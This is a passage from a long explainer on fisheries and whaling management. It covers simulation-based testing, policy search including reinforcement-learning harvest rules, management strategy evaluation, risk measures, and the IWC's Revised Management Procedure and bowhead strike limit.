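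As a shortcut, analysts often take the true biomass from the simulation, add a random error, and treat the result as the manager's estimate instead of fitting the model. But the errors in real estimates may differ in size or pattern. In 2008, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fisheries in the North Atlantic, compared a full simulation with a shortcut and found that a different harvest rule performed best in each. ICES later reviewed 18 evaluations and found that only four had simulated the actual stock assessment.

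The shortcut is a serious problem for the computational argument because it makes testing feasible by changing the policy under test. To limit the damage, the analysts who tested the Pacific sardine rules with a shortcut based the size of its errors on a separate simulation of the real assessment method. Punt and colleagues suggest running a few full simulations to check whether the approximation is good enough. They also recommend early tests with perfect data and no random variation. A policy that does poorly under these conditions is almost certain to fail in harder ones, so analysts can drop it before spending weeks on it.

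### The best score on a short list

Testing gives no information about policies that nobody proposed. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that a good rule may be missing because the analysts didn't think of it or because national law prescribes a particular form. The earlier paper *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers build simulations that need supercomputers but then analyse "a space of policies that would fit on index cards".

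The more policies are compared, the more the highest score tends to overstate that policy's performance. Suppose all the policies are equally good, and random variation between runs gives each score a standard error of 0.01. The highest of ten scores will be about 0.015 too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.032 too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It arises even when every score is unbiased, because the policy with the highest score is likely to have been lucky.

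Running the winner again with new random numbers removes this bias from its score, though not from the choice of the winner. It also doesn't correct for a policy that won because it happened to suit the 50 models used in the search. Such a policy will probably do somewhat worse on 50 others, so analysts who search through many policies should also keep some models back for a final test.

### Searching with a simulator

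Many methods that use the simulator to search fall between a short list and exact optimisation. The simplest is to choose a family of rules with a few adjustable numbers and tune those numbers. Fishery managers often tune a rule until it meets a stated target, but an analyst can also tune it to maximise average utility.

In *Pretty darn good control*, the rules for two fished species have two parameters, one for each species. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tried 51 values of each, for a total of 2,601 rules, and ran each rule 100 times for up to 200 years. This takes up to 52 million simulated years, about twice as many as the earlier test of ten policies on 50 models, and is feasible with a fast model. However, a grid with 51 values for each of ten parameters would have more than 10¹⁷ rules. The curse of dimensionality returns, but it now depends on the number of parameters in the rule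 instead of the number of variables in the ecosystem.

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials because it fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and uses it to choose which parameter values to try next. Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, apply it to agent-based models, which simulate many individual people or firms. They test it on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents gathering a resource. Hundreds or thousands of runs of this model can take several hours. Before optimising, they test statistically whether the best policy depends on the uncertain conditions. If it doesn't, no compromise between models is necessary, as with the escapement target for a logistic stock when only r is uncertain.

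Many-objective search scores catch, stock and other objectives separately instead of combining them into one number. An evolutionary algorithm generates many policies, simulates them, and keeps those that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The analysts then test the remaining policies on a wide range of models, as in Robust Decision Making, and the manager chooses among them.

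Searching with a single model before testing robustness can discard the best candidate. In the earlier table with K = 100 units, a harvest rate of 0.15 was the only one of the four that passed in all three models. On the slow stock, with r = 0.2, that rate gives a catch of 3.75 units and a stock of 25, while 0.10 gives a catch of 5 and a stock of 50. An analyst who searches only on this stock would therefore drop 0.15 before testing its robustness. A search on the stock with r = 0.4 would have kept it.

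Analysts can prevent this by searching over several models at once, scoring each candidate in every model before the algorithm selects which to keep. With 10,000 candidates, 50 models, 100 runs and 50 years, this takes 2.5 billion steps, a hundred times as many as the earlier test. If the algorithm combines the scores, the analyst must also choose between an average, a worst case and the share of models passed, so the dispute over these rules arises again in the search.

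### Reinforcement learning for harvest rules

Reinforcement learning searches through much more flexible rules. A program manages a simulated fishery, receives a reward after each action, and gradually changes its rule to increase its reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. The program needs only a simulator it can run many times, not a table of all the states.

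*Pretty darn good control* compares this approach with two conventional policies, constant escapement and a constant harvest rate, in four simulated fisheries. The first and simplest has one species with a tipping point. The other three have two competing fish species and a predator. The fleet catches one of the competing species in the second fishery and both in the third and fourth. In the fourth, the growth rate of one species also falls by half over 100 years. The reward is the total catch over 200 years, but a run ends early, with a penalty, if any species falls below 0.05 (the natural range is roughly 0.5 to 1). Training took at most an hour on two graphics processors.

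In the one-species fishery, the program arrived at constant escapement, the best rule there. When the fleet caught only one of three species, all the policies did about equally well. When it caught two, the learned policy did best, even when growth declined. Constant escapement came last in these two fisheries, behind even the constant harvest rate, mostly because the stocks often collapsed early. The learned policy looks much like constant escapement, except that the target for each species depends on how many of the others there are.

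The study gives good evidence that learning can find a better policy for a given complex model, but it doesn't show that the policy is robust. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied all the parameters at random, with average spreads of 4% to 20%, and the learned policies kept their advantage. But they trained a new policy for each set of parameters, which a manager who doesn't know the parameters can't do. They also compared the learned policies only with constant escapement, the weaker of the two conventional policies in that fishery. The simulated manager knows the exact size of every stock, and the fleet always takes the intended catch.

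The 2025 walleye study drops the assumption of perfect knowledge. It covers about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada, where a lottery allocates the right to keep fish. The number of young fish varies moderately in a typical year, but each year has a 2.5% chance of producing a generation 10 to 30 times as large as usual. The manager sees only survey estimates of total biomass and, in some cases, the mean weight of the fish, each with an error of about 10%.

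Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared five harvest rules. One takes a constant share of the fish. Two follow the precautionary form that the Canadian government recommends, which allows no fishing below a lower biomass limit, raises the harvest rate linearly between that limit and an upper one, and keeps the rate constant above the upper limit. The standard version derives the two limits and the maximum rate from the best constant rate, and the tuned version finds them by Bayesian optimisation. The last two rules are neural networks, one using only biomass as input and the other using biomass and mean weight.

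They optimised the rules separately for three objectives: total catch, a risk-averse utility that favours steady catches, and a trophy utility that counts only fish above the tenth age class. These are the average totals over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each:

| Rule | Total catch | Risk-averse utility | Trophy utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
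| Tuned precautionary rule | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Network, biomass only | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Network, biomass and mean weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

For total catch, a rule with three tuned numbers did as well as networks with thousands. It also beat the constant rate by 7% and the standard rate by 11%. These differences are real within the model, because the average of 500 simulations has a standard error of about 1. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues describe all five rules as essentially equal on this objective because their averages lie within one standard deviation of the best, but that standard deviation, about 25, measures how much single simulations vary.

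For trophy fishing, by contrast, the network given mean weight as an input earns about 30% more than any other rule. After a very large generation appears, its policy restricts fishing for years while the fish grow, then takes up to three-quarters of them in a short burst. A list of rules based on biomass alone could not include this policy, because many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones. An analyst might still have thought of it, since Carl Walters, a co-author of the study, had shown in 1969 that fishing in pulses can be optimal when the fleet can't avoid catching small fish.

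The table also shows that these searches don't always find the best available rule. The standard precautionary rule belongs to the family searched during tuning, yet it beats the tuned rule on trophy utility by 91.3 to 88.5. The network with two observations could match the other network by ignoring the weights, but it does worse on the risk-averse utility. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that a larger network and longer training would help.

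All these scores come from the same walleye model used to optimise the rules, so they don't show whether the rules would still work well if that model is wrong. The natural next step is to draw a different candidate model for each training run, so the program has to find one policy that works across all of them. *Pretty darn good control* mentions this kind of training but leaves it to future work because it needs considerably more computing.

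For small problems, learning has no such advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares several methods on a single logistic stock, using dynamic programming on a grid as the reference. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error, performs worse than dynamic programming.

### What remains of the computational argument

The two harvest-rule studies, both co-authored by Boettiger, considerably weaken the computational argument in *The Forecast Trap*. Exact optimisation is still impossible for most realistic models, but searching for a good policy, like testing one, needs only a working simulator. The difference in computation then depends on how many candidates the search has to try. Tuning a walleye rule took 70 candidates, each with 250 simulations of 1,000 years, or 17.5 million simulated years in total. Training a network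 took 6 million steps and a little under two hours on one graphics processor. Both searches were smaller than the test of ten policies on 50 models.

Computing time is still a strong argument against searching through many candidate policies when each run is slow. If a single test takes three weeks, as it does for the pollock policy, testing 70 candidates one after another takes about four years. The argument also has some merit when a policy has to work across many models, because each added model has to be run for every candidate.

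A search also doesn't replace testing. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a policy is close to optimal or measure how far it falls short, so, as *Pretty darn good control* acknowledges, analysts can generally judge a learned policy only by comparing it with others. Regret is also hard to measure in a complex model, because nobody knows the best attainable result. Analysts have to use the best one found so far, which can make regret look too small. In trophy fishing, the constant harvest rate would be the best known rule, with a regret of zero, if not for the network that takes mean weight as an input. Comparison with that network shows that the constant rate's regret is at least 30 out of 127.

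## How management strategy evaluation works

A management strategy evaluation (MSE) tests the whole annual management process, from the survey to the catch limit, on a simulated fishery. The operating model represents the real fishery and contains a stock whose exact size the analyst knows. An observation model adds errors to the true figures to produce survey results and catch records like those that managers would receive. The management procedure specifies which data to collect, how to analyse them and what rule sets the catch limit.

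Each simulated year follows the same loop. The procedure uses the data to set a total allowable catch, the fleet takes a catch that may differ from it, the catch changes the stock, and the changed stock produces the next year's data. According to *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures* (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007), analysts typically run the loop for 10 to 20 years for fish and longer for slow-breeding animals such as whales. They repeat each run 100 times or more with different random errors.

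Bertignac, Bjornsson and colleagues (2019), in *Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE2)*, say that only data should pass from the operating model to the procedure, and only the catch limit or other regulation should pass back. A procedure that used the true stock size would perform better in simulation than it could in practice. Punt and colleagues don't count a simulation as an MSE if it lets managers set and achieve the intended level of fishing exactly. By that standard, the experiments in *Pretty darn good control* would not qualify.

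### Three years under a simple rule

Some procedures compare an abundance index, which is any measurement that should rise and fall with the stock, with a target. One version is

TAC(t) = TAC(t−1) × [1 + λ(I(t) − I*)/I*]

I(t) is the index in year t, I* is its target, and λ determines how strongly the TAC responds to the gap between them. Punt and colleagues describe such a rule for South African rock lobster, with the fleet's catch rate as the index. Many procedures also limit how much the TAC may change from one year to the next.

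This example uses the logistic stock with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 tonnes, without random variation. The stock is 600 tonnes, last year's TAC was 120 tonnes, the target is 700 tonnes, λ is 1, and the TAC may change by at most 10% a year. The first table uses an accurate survey, and the second uses one that reads 25% too high.

| Year | Stock | Survey | Change the rule calls for | Change allowed | TAC |
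|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | −14.3% | −10% | 108 |
| 2 | 612 | 612 | −12.6% | −10% | 97 |
| 3 | 634 | 634 | −9.5% | −9.5% | 88 |

| Year | Stock | Survey | Change the rule calls for | Change allowed | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 750 | +7.1% | +7.1% | 129 |
| 2 | 591 | 739 | +5.6% | +5.6% | 136 |
| 3 | 576 | 721 | +2.9% | +2.9% | 140 |

After three years the stock is 662 tonnes with the accurate survey and 559 with the biased one. In a longer run with the accurate survey, the rule keeps cutting the TAC until the stock reaches its target, so the TAC falls to 82 tonnes although a stock of 700 tonnes can support 105. The stock then climbs to about 745 tonnes before it settles at 700. An analyst who saw this overshoot might try a smaller λ.

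With the biased survey, the stock eventually settles around 560 tonnes, because the survey reads 700 when the true figure is 560. The managers would believe they had met their target. This bias is harmless because a stock of 560 tonnes grows faster than one of 700, but a larger bias can destroy the stock. If the survey reads 60% too high, the TAC climbs to 191 tonnes by the fifth year. The rule then lets the TAC fall by only 10% a year while the stock falls faster, and the fleet catches the last fish after a little over 20 years. If the rule allowed cuts of any size but still limited increases to 10%, the stock would stop falling at about 320 tonnes.

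Bertignac and colleagues warn about this side effect of caps. A cap also slows recovery from a mistaken cut, so a TAC that drops sharply after one bad estimate can take years to climb back. Some procedures therefore suspend the cap when the data show a serious decline.

### Projections without feedback

A simpler way to assess risk is to fix the catch and project the stock forward. Punt and colleagues say this overstates the risk because it leaves out how managers would react to future data.

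Suppose the managers believe that r is 0.5 and set a TAC of 105 tonnes for a stock of 700 tonnes, but r is really 0.3. The stock can then grow by at most 75 tonnes a year. If the catch stays at 105 tonnes, the stock is gone in the 17th year. With an accurate survey and the rule above, the TAC starts to fall in the second year, and the stock drops to just under 600 tonnes before it recovers. The managers don't need to know the true value of r, because the rule lowers the TAC when the stock declines. This protection depends on the managers following the rule and the fleet keeping to the TAC, so an MSE should also simulate cases where they don't.

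Traditional advice also responds to new data, but less predictably. Scientists produce a "best assessment" of the stock each year and apply a standard such as a target fishing rate to recommend a TAC. They may report confidence intervals and sensitivity tests, but the recommendation comes from the best assessment, and nobody has tested how a long series of these recommendations would perform. In an MSE, the parties agree on the whole formula in advance, so they can compare its results over decades instead of arguing about next year's catch.

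Management strategy evaluation (MSE) takes a good deal of work. *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (Butterworth, 2008) gives 15 months as the typical time to develop a procedure in South Africa. Scientists also have to keep assessing the stock afterwards to check that it remains within the range covered by the tests. Punt and colleagues accept that a badly conducted MSE is likely to be less useful than a best assessment with improvised advice.

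### The seven steps

Punt and colleagues divide an MSE into seven steps:

1. Decision-makers state their objectives, and analysts turn these into statistics that a computer can calculate.
2. The analysts list the uncertainties that the procedure should be able to cope with.
3. They build operating models that cover those uncertainties.
4. They choose the models' parameters, ideally by fitting each model to data from the real fishery, which they call conditioning.
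5. Decision-makers and their advisers propose procedures that they could realistically carry out.
6. The analysts simulate every procedure on every operating model.
7. They summarise the results, and the decision-makers may then reconsider how much weight to give each objective.

The last step can lead back to the first. Butterworth argues that the objectives need not be precise at the start, because decision-makers can't sensibly say how much risk they would accept for a larger catch until they have seen what is possible. This is reasonable, but it weakens the idea of setting minimum standards before looking at the results. A group that sees the results first can push for standards that favour the procedure it already prefers. Butterworth also reports that industry and conservation groups vigorously contest the choice of operating models, since it affects catches over the next few years.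 The International Whaling Commission and South Africa have responded by setting deadlines after which nobody may reopen a completed step.

For the second step, Punt and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Natural processes | The number of young fish varies from year to year |
| Parameters | Scientists have estimated the stock's productivity with some error |
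| Model structure | There may be one breeding stock or two |
| Assessment | The survey is noisy, or the procedure analyses it with a model that differs from the operating model |
| Outcome | The fleet exceeds the TAC, or officials don't adopt it |

A management strategy evaluation should at least include yearly variation in the number of young fish, uncertainty about the stock's productivity and size, and errors in the data. The most important source of uncertainty depends on the fishery. Yearly variation matters little for large whale populations but a great deal for sardine. In some studies, outcome uncertainty, meaning how far results differ from management targets, has mattered more than any other source. Butterworth notes that errors in a model's structure typically affect performance more than random variation or survey error does.

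### Reference and robustness sets

There are usually too many operating models, and they differ too much in plausibility, to give them all equal weight. Analysts therefore put the most plausible and influential ones in a reference set, which they use to develop and compare procedures. For South African hake, Rademeyer and colleagues describe a set of 24 models that combines two assumptions about natural deaths, three about how past catches were divided between two species, and four about steepness, which is how well a depleted stock can still produce young. Steepness often appears in these sets. The models in Mourato, Cardoso and Sant'Ana (2022), *Management Strategy Evaluation for the Western Atlantic Skipjack Tuna*, come from an assessment with nine combinations of growth and steepness.

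The robustness set contains models that are less likely or have less effect on the results. These models might assume, for example, that the survey has been biased for years, that a planned survey doesn't take place, or that the carrying capacity changes. The survey that reads 60% too high would be a natural test for the rule above. Rademeyer and colleagues treat these models as "tick tests". After choosing a procedure on the reference set, the analysts check that its performance doesn't drop unacceptably in any of these models, allowing for how plausible each one is.

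They advise against requiring a procedure to meet the same minimum standard of risk in every model. In their view, such a rule bases the choice on the worst-case model alone, ignoring how plausible that model is and how much catch the fleet would give up. Common MSE practice differs from a strict search for a policy that passes in every model, because a procedure can fail a robustness test and still be adopted if the decision-makers consider the failure mild or the model far-fetched.

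Some evaluations cover far fewer models. Bertignac and colleagues reviewed about 30 requests that ICES had handled since 2013. ICES's evaluations usually relied on a single operating model of the stock's history, taken from the agreed assessment. The analysts often varied the future supply of young fish, but rarely or never tested structural alternatives such as a different rate of natural deaths. Such an evaluation shows whether a procedure can cope with chance and noisy data, but provides little information about its performance across "the widest possible array" of models that Boettiger has in mind.

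### Empirical and model-based procedures

The rule in the example is an empirical procedure because it puts the survey result straight into a formula. A model-based procedure first fits a population model to the data and then sets the TAC from the estimated stock. The fitted model is usually much simpler than the operating model.

Model-based procedures tend to give steadier TACs because they use many years of data at once, whereas an empirical rule that follows recent trends reacts more to noise. They can also improve their estimate of the stock's productivity as data accumulate. Empirical procedures are faster to test and easier to explain to the people they affect. Their main weakness is that nobody may know the size at which the stock will settle. The example avoids this by measuring the index in tonnes, but a manager can't work out how many fish are in the sea from a target catch rate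 of, say, 2 kilograms per trap alone.

Butterworth replies that a model-based procedure's stated target is also partly an illusion. Random variation and estimation errors can make the stock settle far from that target, so analysts have to simulate a procedure of either type, model-based or empirical, to learn where the stock will settle. He recommends empirical procedures mainly because fishers and officials understand them more easily. A year earlier, he and his co-authors had called procedures based on a simple population model "often" a prudent choice.

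A more realistic model inside the procedure doesn't necessarily lead to better management. Rademeyer and colleagues describe André Punt's 1993 comparison of two procedures for South African hake. One used a simple model of total biomass, and the other used a more detailed method that tracked fish by age. The simple one performed better, although it was less like the operating model. The detailed method tended to follow noise in the data, which made the TAC more variable without improving performance in other ways. This result also supports Boettiger's main argument, since a more accurate description of the stock again led to a worse policy.

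ICES has mostly tested model-based rules, but its advice has shifted. *The third Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations* (ICES, 2020) recommended more flexible approaches, including empirical procedures, and was meant to inform an update of the 2019 guidelines.

### Catch, stability and stock size

Punt and colleagues want every MSE to report at least the average catch, how much it varies and the effect on the stock. A common measure of variation is the average yearly change in the TAC, divided by the average catch. In the three-year example, this is 11% with the accurate survey and 5% with the biased one. The average catch is also higher with the biased survey, at 135 tonnes instead of 98, so the problem shows up only in the stock size.

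Fishers and officials often find statistics such as standard deviations hard to interpret. Punt and colleagues suggest replacing a standard deviation with something like the share of years in which the catch falls below a desirable level. Rademeyer and colleagues recommend "worm plots", which show a handful of simulated futures as separate lines, so that people can see how variable a typical future may be. In some South African fisheries, decision-makers have also managed simulated stocks, receiving only the data they would have in reality.

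### Three definitions of risk

ICES calls a long-term plan precautionary if there is at most a 5% chance that the spawning stock falls below Blim, the limit under which reproduction may suffer. This definition can be read in at least three ways. Bertignac and colleagues illustrate them with a plan whose risk is greatest in the third and fourth years, when the stock has a 22% chance of being below Blim. After the tenth year the chance is close to zero.

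| Measure | Meaning | Years 1–10 | Years 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prob1 | Average of the yearly probabilities | 6% | 3% |
| Prob2 | Probability of falling below the limit at least once | 40% | 42% |
| Prob3 | Highest of the yearly probabilities | 22% | 22% |

Over 20 years, the plan meets a 5% standard under Prob1 but fails by a wide margin under Prob2 and Prob3. Of the three measures, ICES chose Prob3. Prob1 is a poor guide to danger in the early years because adding safe years at the end always lowers it. Prob2 tends to be high for short-lived fish, whose numbers swing widely, even if they recover quickly.

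ICES's *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary* applies to plans evaluated from 2013 onwards, with one criterion for medium- and long-lived stocks and a similar one for short-lived species. No plan could pass in the first year for a stock that starts below the limit, so a recovery plan must instead give a 95% chance that the stock will be above the limit by a stated year.

Prob3 is awkward to estimate. Suppose the true risk is 4% in each of ten years and the analyst does 1,000 runs. Each yearly estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 5%. A plan that meets the standard can therefore appear to fail it. Once the simulated stock has settled down, the true average and the true maximum are equal, so Bertignac and colleagues recommend calculating the average instead.

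A more basic difficulty is that the estimated risk depends on how much uncertainty the analysts include. A team that adds uncertainty about natural deaths will usually get a wider spread of stock sizes, and so a higher risk for a plan that was comfortably above the limit. The plan could then fail only because its evaluation was more thorough. Bertignac and colleagues conclude that science can't establish whether the absolute risk is above or below 5%, and that an MSE is better at comparing procedures with each other. They suggest common assumptions for calculating the risk if ICES keeps the 5% standard. Common assumptions would make plans easier to compare, but the calculated risk still wouldn't be a reliable estimate of the real danger.

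Butterworth describes a related problem with South African sardine, for which estimates of the natural death rate changed repeatedly between 1993 and 2007. The death rate affects how much the stock would fluctuate without fishing, so scientists had to keep changing the acceptable probability of a low stock. Punt and colleagues mention one solution, which is to measure how much fishing raises the probability of a low stock compared with no fishing.

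### Tuning

Most procedures contain numbers that analysts can adjust, such as λ and I* in the example. Analysts tune a procedure by adjusting these numbers until it reaches a chosen target across the reference set. If they tune two procedures to leave the same amount of fish in the sea, decision-makers can compare the two procedures' catches directly.

The choice of target matters because a strategy can meet a median target and still fail under some models. In the earlier example with K = 100 units and three values of r, tuning a constant harvest rate until the median long-run stock is 50 units gives a rate of 0.20, which wipes out the slow-growing stock. Butterworth reports that South African scientists have generally judged recovery by medians and considered the spread only qualitatively, except for sardine and anchovy.

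Punt and colleagues point out that medians have the advantage of staying fairly stable when analysts change which models are in a balanced set, while the extremes can move a lot. But a median is stable largely because it ignores how bad the worst results are. The commission for southern bluefin tuna instead asked for a 70% chance of reaching a given stock size by 2035, which forced its scientists to decide how much weight to give each model.

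According to Butterworth, South African analysts have sometimes tuned a procedure's parameters to avoid any large change in the first year's TAC, as a "sweetener" to persuade the industry to accept the formula and the cuts it might bring later.

### Choosing a procedure

In principle, a computer could make the final choice by selecting the procedure with the highest expected utility, if decision-makers supplied a utility function and a probability for each operating model. Punt and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no procedure in use that had been chosen this way. They say attempts to base an MSE on a utility function had mostly failed because decision-makers want to see how each candidate performs on each objective and what they would give up by choosing it.

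In 2010, David Miller and Peter Shelton proposed an alternative based on satisficing. Decision-makers consider only the candidate procedures that meet certain minimum standards, then use their judgement to weigh the remaining trade-offs, such as a larger catch against a steadier one. This differs from robust satisficing as decision theorists define it, because nobody counts the share of models in which a procedure meets the standards.

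ICES also rejects failures first, but often then compares the remaining options with the one that gives the highest yield. Many of the requests it receives concern a rule with two numbers, a target fishing rate and a trigger stock size below which the rate falls in proportion to the stock. Analysts simulate a grid of combinations and mark those that fail the 5% standard in red. Among the others, they may mark in green every combination that gives at least 95% of the highest remaining yield. This is constrained optimisation, although the green area usually leaves managers some choice.

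Optimal policies can also serve as benchmarks. Punt and colleagues recommend testing the procedure with the highest average catch, even if nobody intends to adopt it, because it helps people judge whether the differences among the real candidates are large enough to matter. Testing a version that uses the exact stock size shows how much the results could improve with better data.

How much analysts optimise can depend on the time available. For fish stocks shared by the EU and Norway, ICES (2019) looked for the combinations of target and trigger that would give the highest long-term yield while meeting the precautionary standard. When ICES then received a late request for a version of the herring plan with a target fishing rate of zero for the youngest fish, it ran this as a sensitivity test on the existing plan instead of searching for a new optimum.

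## Whales, anchovy and tuna: what was tested and what followed

The record of a management procedure includes its results in simulation, whether managers adopted and followed it, and what happened to the real stock afterwards. People care most about the real stock, but changes in it are the hardest evidence to interpret. A stock may recover because of earlier catch cuts, or because a few good years produced many young fish.

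### The whaling competition

Before 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set catch limits the traditional way, from a best assessment of each stock. Its scientists often couldn't agree on the assessments. Surveys were imprecise, old catch records were unreliable, and nobody knew how fast whale populations could grow or where one stock ended and the next began. According to Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, these disagreements were a major reason for the moratorium on commercial whaling that the commission declared in 1982.

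The scientific committee then looked for a rule that would work without answers to those questions. The commission gave it three objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock below 54% of its carrying capacity, and the highest continuing yield. Limiting the risk of depletion had priority. A procedure had to set a catch of zero for any stock it assessed as below 54%, so the danger was overestimating a depleted stock and allowing whaling to continue. Kirkwood and Smith call the 54% level essentially arbitrary and highly conservative. They think it may suit whales, since many people would prefer no commercial whaling at all, but would be much less appropriate for many fish.

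In each trial, a computer simulated an unexploited whale population, removed the historical catches, and applied one of five competing management procedures to the remaining whales for 100 years. The analysts repeated every trial at least 100 times. The "base case" trials were fairly mild, with conventional population models and unbiased surveys. The robustness trials included surveys that were biased or became more biased over time, false catch histories, epidemics, and environmental deterioration that reduced both carrying capacity and productivity. Another set combined the factors that had mattered most on their own, because changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between them.

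Two of the statistics measured mistaken whaling. One was the smallest population at which a procedure still allowed a catch. The other compared the time a depleted stock took to recover with the time it would have taken without whaling. Both are needed because a procedure may allow catches from a stock at 50% of carrying capacity but keep them so small that they hardly delay its recovery.

By 1991 all five procedures had performed satisfactorily, so minimum standards alone could not decide the competition. The commission later adopted the best performer, developed by Justin Cooke, so the selection amounted to satisficing followed by ranking. Most of the procedures did fairly well on the base case trials and differed much more on the robustness trials, so a contest under conventional assumptions would have given the committee little basis for choosing.

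Cooke's procedure fits a simple population model to the catches and surveys. The fit gives a range of plausible values for the number of whales P, their number as a share of carrying capacity D, and a productivity parameter μ. For each plausible combination, the procedure calculates a catch:

L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54, and L = 0 otherwise

With 8,000 whales at 80% of carrying capacity and μ = 0.02, for example, L is about 125 whales. The procedure then takes a fixed percentile of the possible catches, about the 41st under the commission's tuning. If these catches follow a bell curve centred on 125 with a standard deviation of 40, the catch limit is 116. If poorer data raise the standard deviation to 100, the limit falls to 102.

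Whalers therefore gain from better surveys. Butterworth adds that the catch limit shrinks each year if too much time passes without a new survey. Kirkwood and Smith say the automatic adjustment for precision was important to the procedure's good performance. They also report that a more realistic population model inside the procedure would not necessarily have improved it. Similarly, the simple model did better in the comparison for South African hake.

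The commission accepted the catch formula in 1992 and adopted the complete Revised Management Procedure in 1994, but it has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit. It wanted to agree on an inspection and enforcement scheme first. Negotiations on the scheme reached an impasse in 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

Norway and Japan have used the procedure on their own. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, report that Norway manages its minke whaling with the formula. They describe three tunings, which leave the median simulated stock at 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity after 100 years. The commission had chosen 72%. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling that July. Its RMP Team calculated the first limits with Norwegian computer code and the 60% tuning (*Catch limits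 for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*). The Fisheries Agency of Japan has since published a similar calculation for fin whales, from 2023, with a report by an outside panel.

The 60% tuning allows larger catches than the 72% tuning. Simulation can show how each would affect the stock, but the choice between them depends on how many whales people want to leave in the sea, and two governments following the same tested procedure can disagree about that.

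Simulations therefore provide strong evidence for the procedure, but there is little evidence from elsewhere. As late as 2008, the simulation trials that adapted the procedure to particular whale stocks still left out random variation in births and deaths, although such variation probably matters less for whales than for short-lived fish. The growth of whale populations since the 1980s cannot be attributed to the procedure, because most of those populations have had no commercial whaling to regulate.

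### The bowhead strike limit

The commission does use a tested rule for the bowhead whales of the Bering, Chukchi and Beaufort Seas. Commercial whalers hunted this stock from 1848 until 1914. NOAA Fisheries' *2023 SAR Bowhead Whale Western Arctic Stock* (2024) puts the stock at 10,400 to 23,000 whales before commercial whaling and fewer than 3,000 when it ended. Native communities in Alaska and Chukotka, in the Russian Far East, still hunt bowheads for food and as part of their culture.

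For these hunts, the United States and Russia state how many whales their communities need, and the scientists judge whether the stock can support that number. The commission doesn't try to maximise the catch. The limit applies to strikes, because a whale that hunters hit and then lose may also die. Before the present rule, scientists compared the stated need with a deliberately low estimate of the replacement yield, the number of whales people could remove each year without shrinking the stock.

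Work on a new rule began in 1995, again as a competition. The teams didn't know the stock's productivity, its original size, or how biased the surveys might be. They also had to allow for the communities' needs growing over a century. As Punt and colleagues describe, the performance statistics covered the share of need a rule satisfied, the variation in strikes, and the size of the stock relative to carrying capacity. The statistics left out extinction risk because it was zero for every rule in every plausible simulation.

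The commission adopted the average of the best two entries rather than any single entry. This average is known as the Bowhead Strike Limit Algorithm. If one rule gives 60 strikes and the other 74, the limit is 67. Averaging reduces the errors peculiar to either rule, but not the errors they share.

Givens, in *Empirical estimation of safe aboriginal whaling limits for bowhead whales*, sets out one of the two rules. The rule fits a simple population model to the surveys to estimate the carrying capacity, yearly growth and current stock, then combines these estimates in a formula. To set the numbers in that formula, Givens compared the rule's strike limits with the ideal limits in four trials, ranging from the best case to the worst, and minimised the weighted sum of the squared relative errors. A limit that was too high counted 1.5 times as much as one that was too low by the same proportion,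 and three times as much in the worst case.

Half of this robust policy began as the optimal solution for four weighted models. The scientific committee then tested it on many more scenarios.

Three adjustments follow the formula. Suppose that both the previous limit and the present need are 67 strikes a year:

| Situation | Adjustment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The formula gives 64 | This meets at least 95% of need, so the limit rises to the full need | 67 |
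| The formula gives 50 | The limit may not fall below 90% of the previous one | 60 |
| The formula gives 50 and the stock appears moderately depleted | A further cut of 30% | 42 |
| The estimated stock is below 2,000 whales | Hunting stops | 0 |

The protective cuts override the limit on yearly changes, so they avoid the problem a 10% cap caused in the earlier survey example. The threshold for the 30% cut starts at 4,400 whales and rises to 6,700 over 35 years.

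The rule tends to reduce the strikes whenever the data suggest that the stock is in danger, even if the data are wrong. Communities may then get fewer whales than they need while the stock is safe. Givens accepts this shortfall because the commission gives the highest priority to protecting the stock and the lowest to meeting need. He also found that meeting the last few percent of need usually adds disproportionate risk.

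In 2002, the year the commission endorsed the rule, some scientists questioned one of its main assumptions, that the whales formed a single breeding stock. North Slope Borough's *Stock Structure and Genetics* recounts that early genetic studies suggested there might be two or more. The number of stocks can greatly change the effect of the hunt. Taking 67 whales a year from a single stock of 10,500 removes about 0.6% of it. If 1,000 of those whales formed a separate stock and supplied half the hunt, that stock would lose more than 3% a year.

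A review that ended in 2007 considered over 40 papers and simulated the rule under four hypotheses about stock structure, two of which involved more than one stock. The rule performed robustly under all four. The scientific committee also concluded that the evidence favoured a single stock. The simulation result is the more useful reason to keep the rule, because it would still hold if later genetic work favoured multiple stocks.

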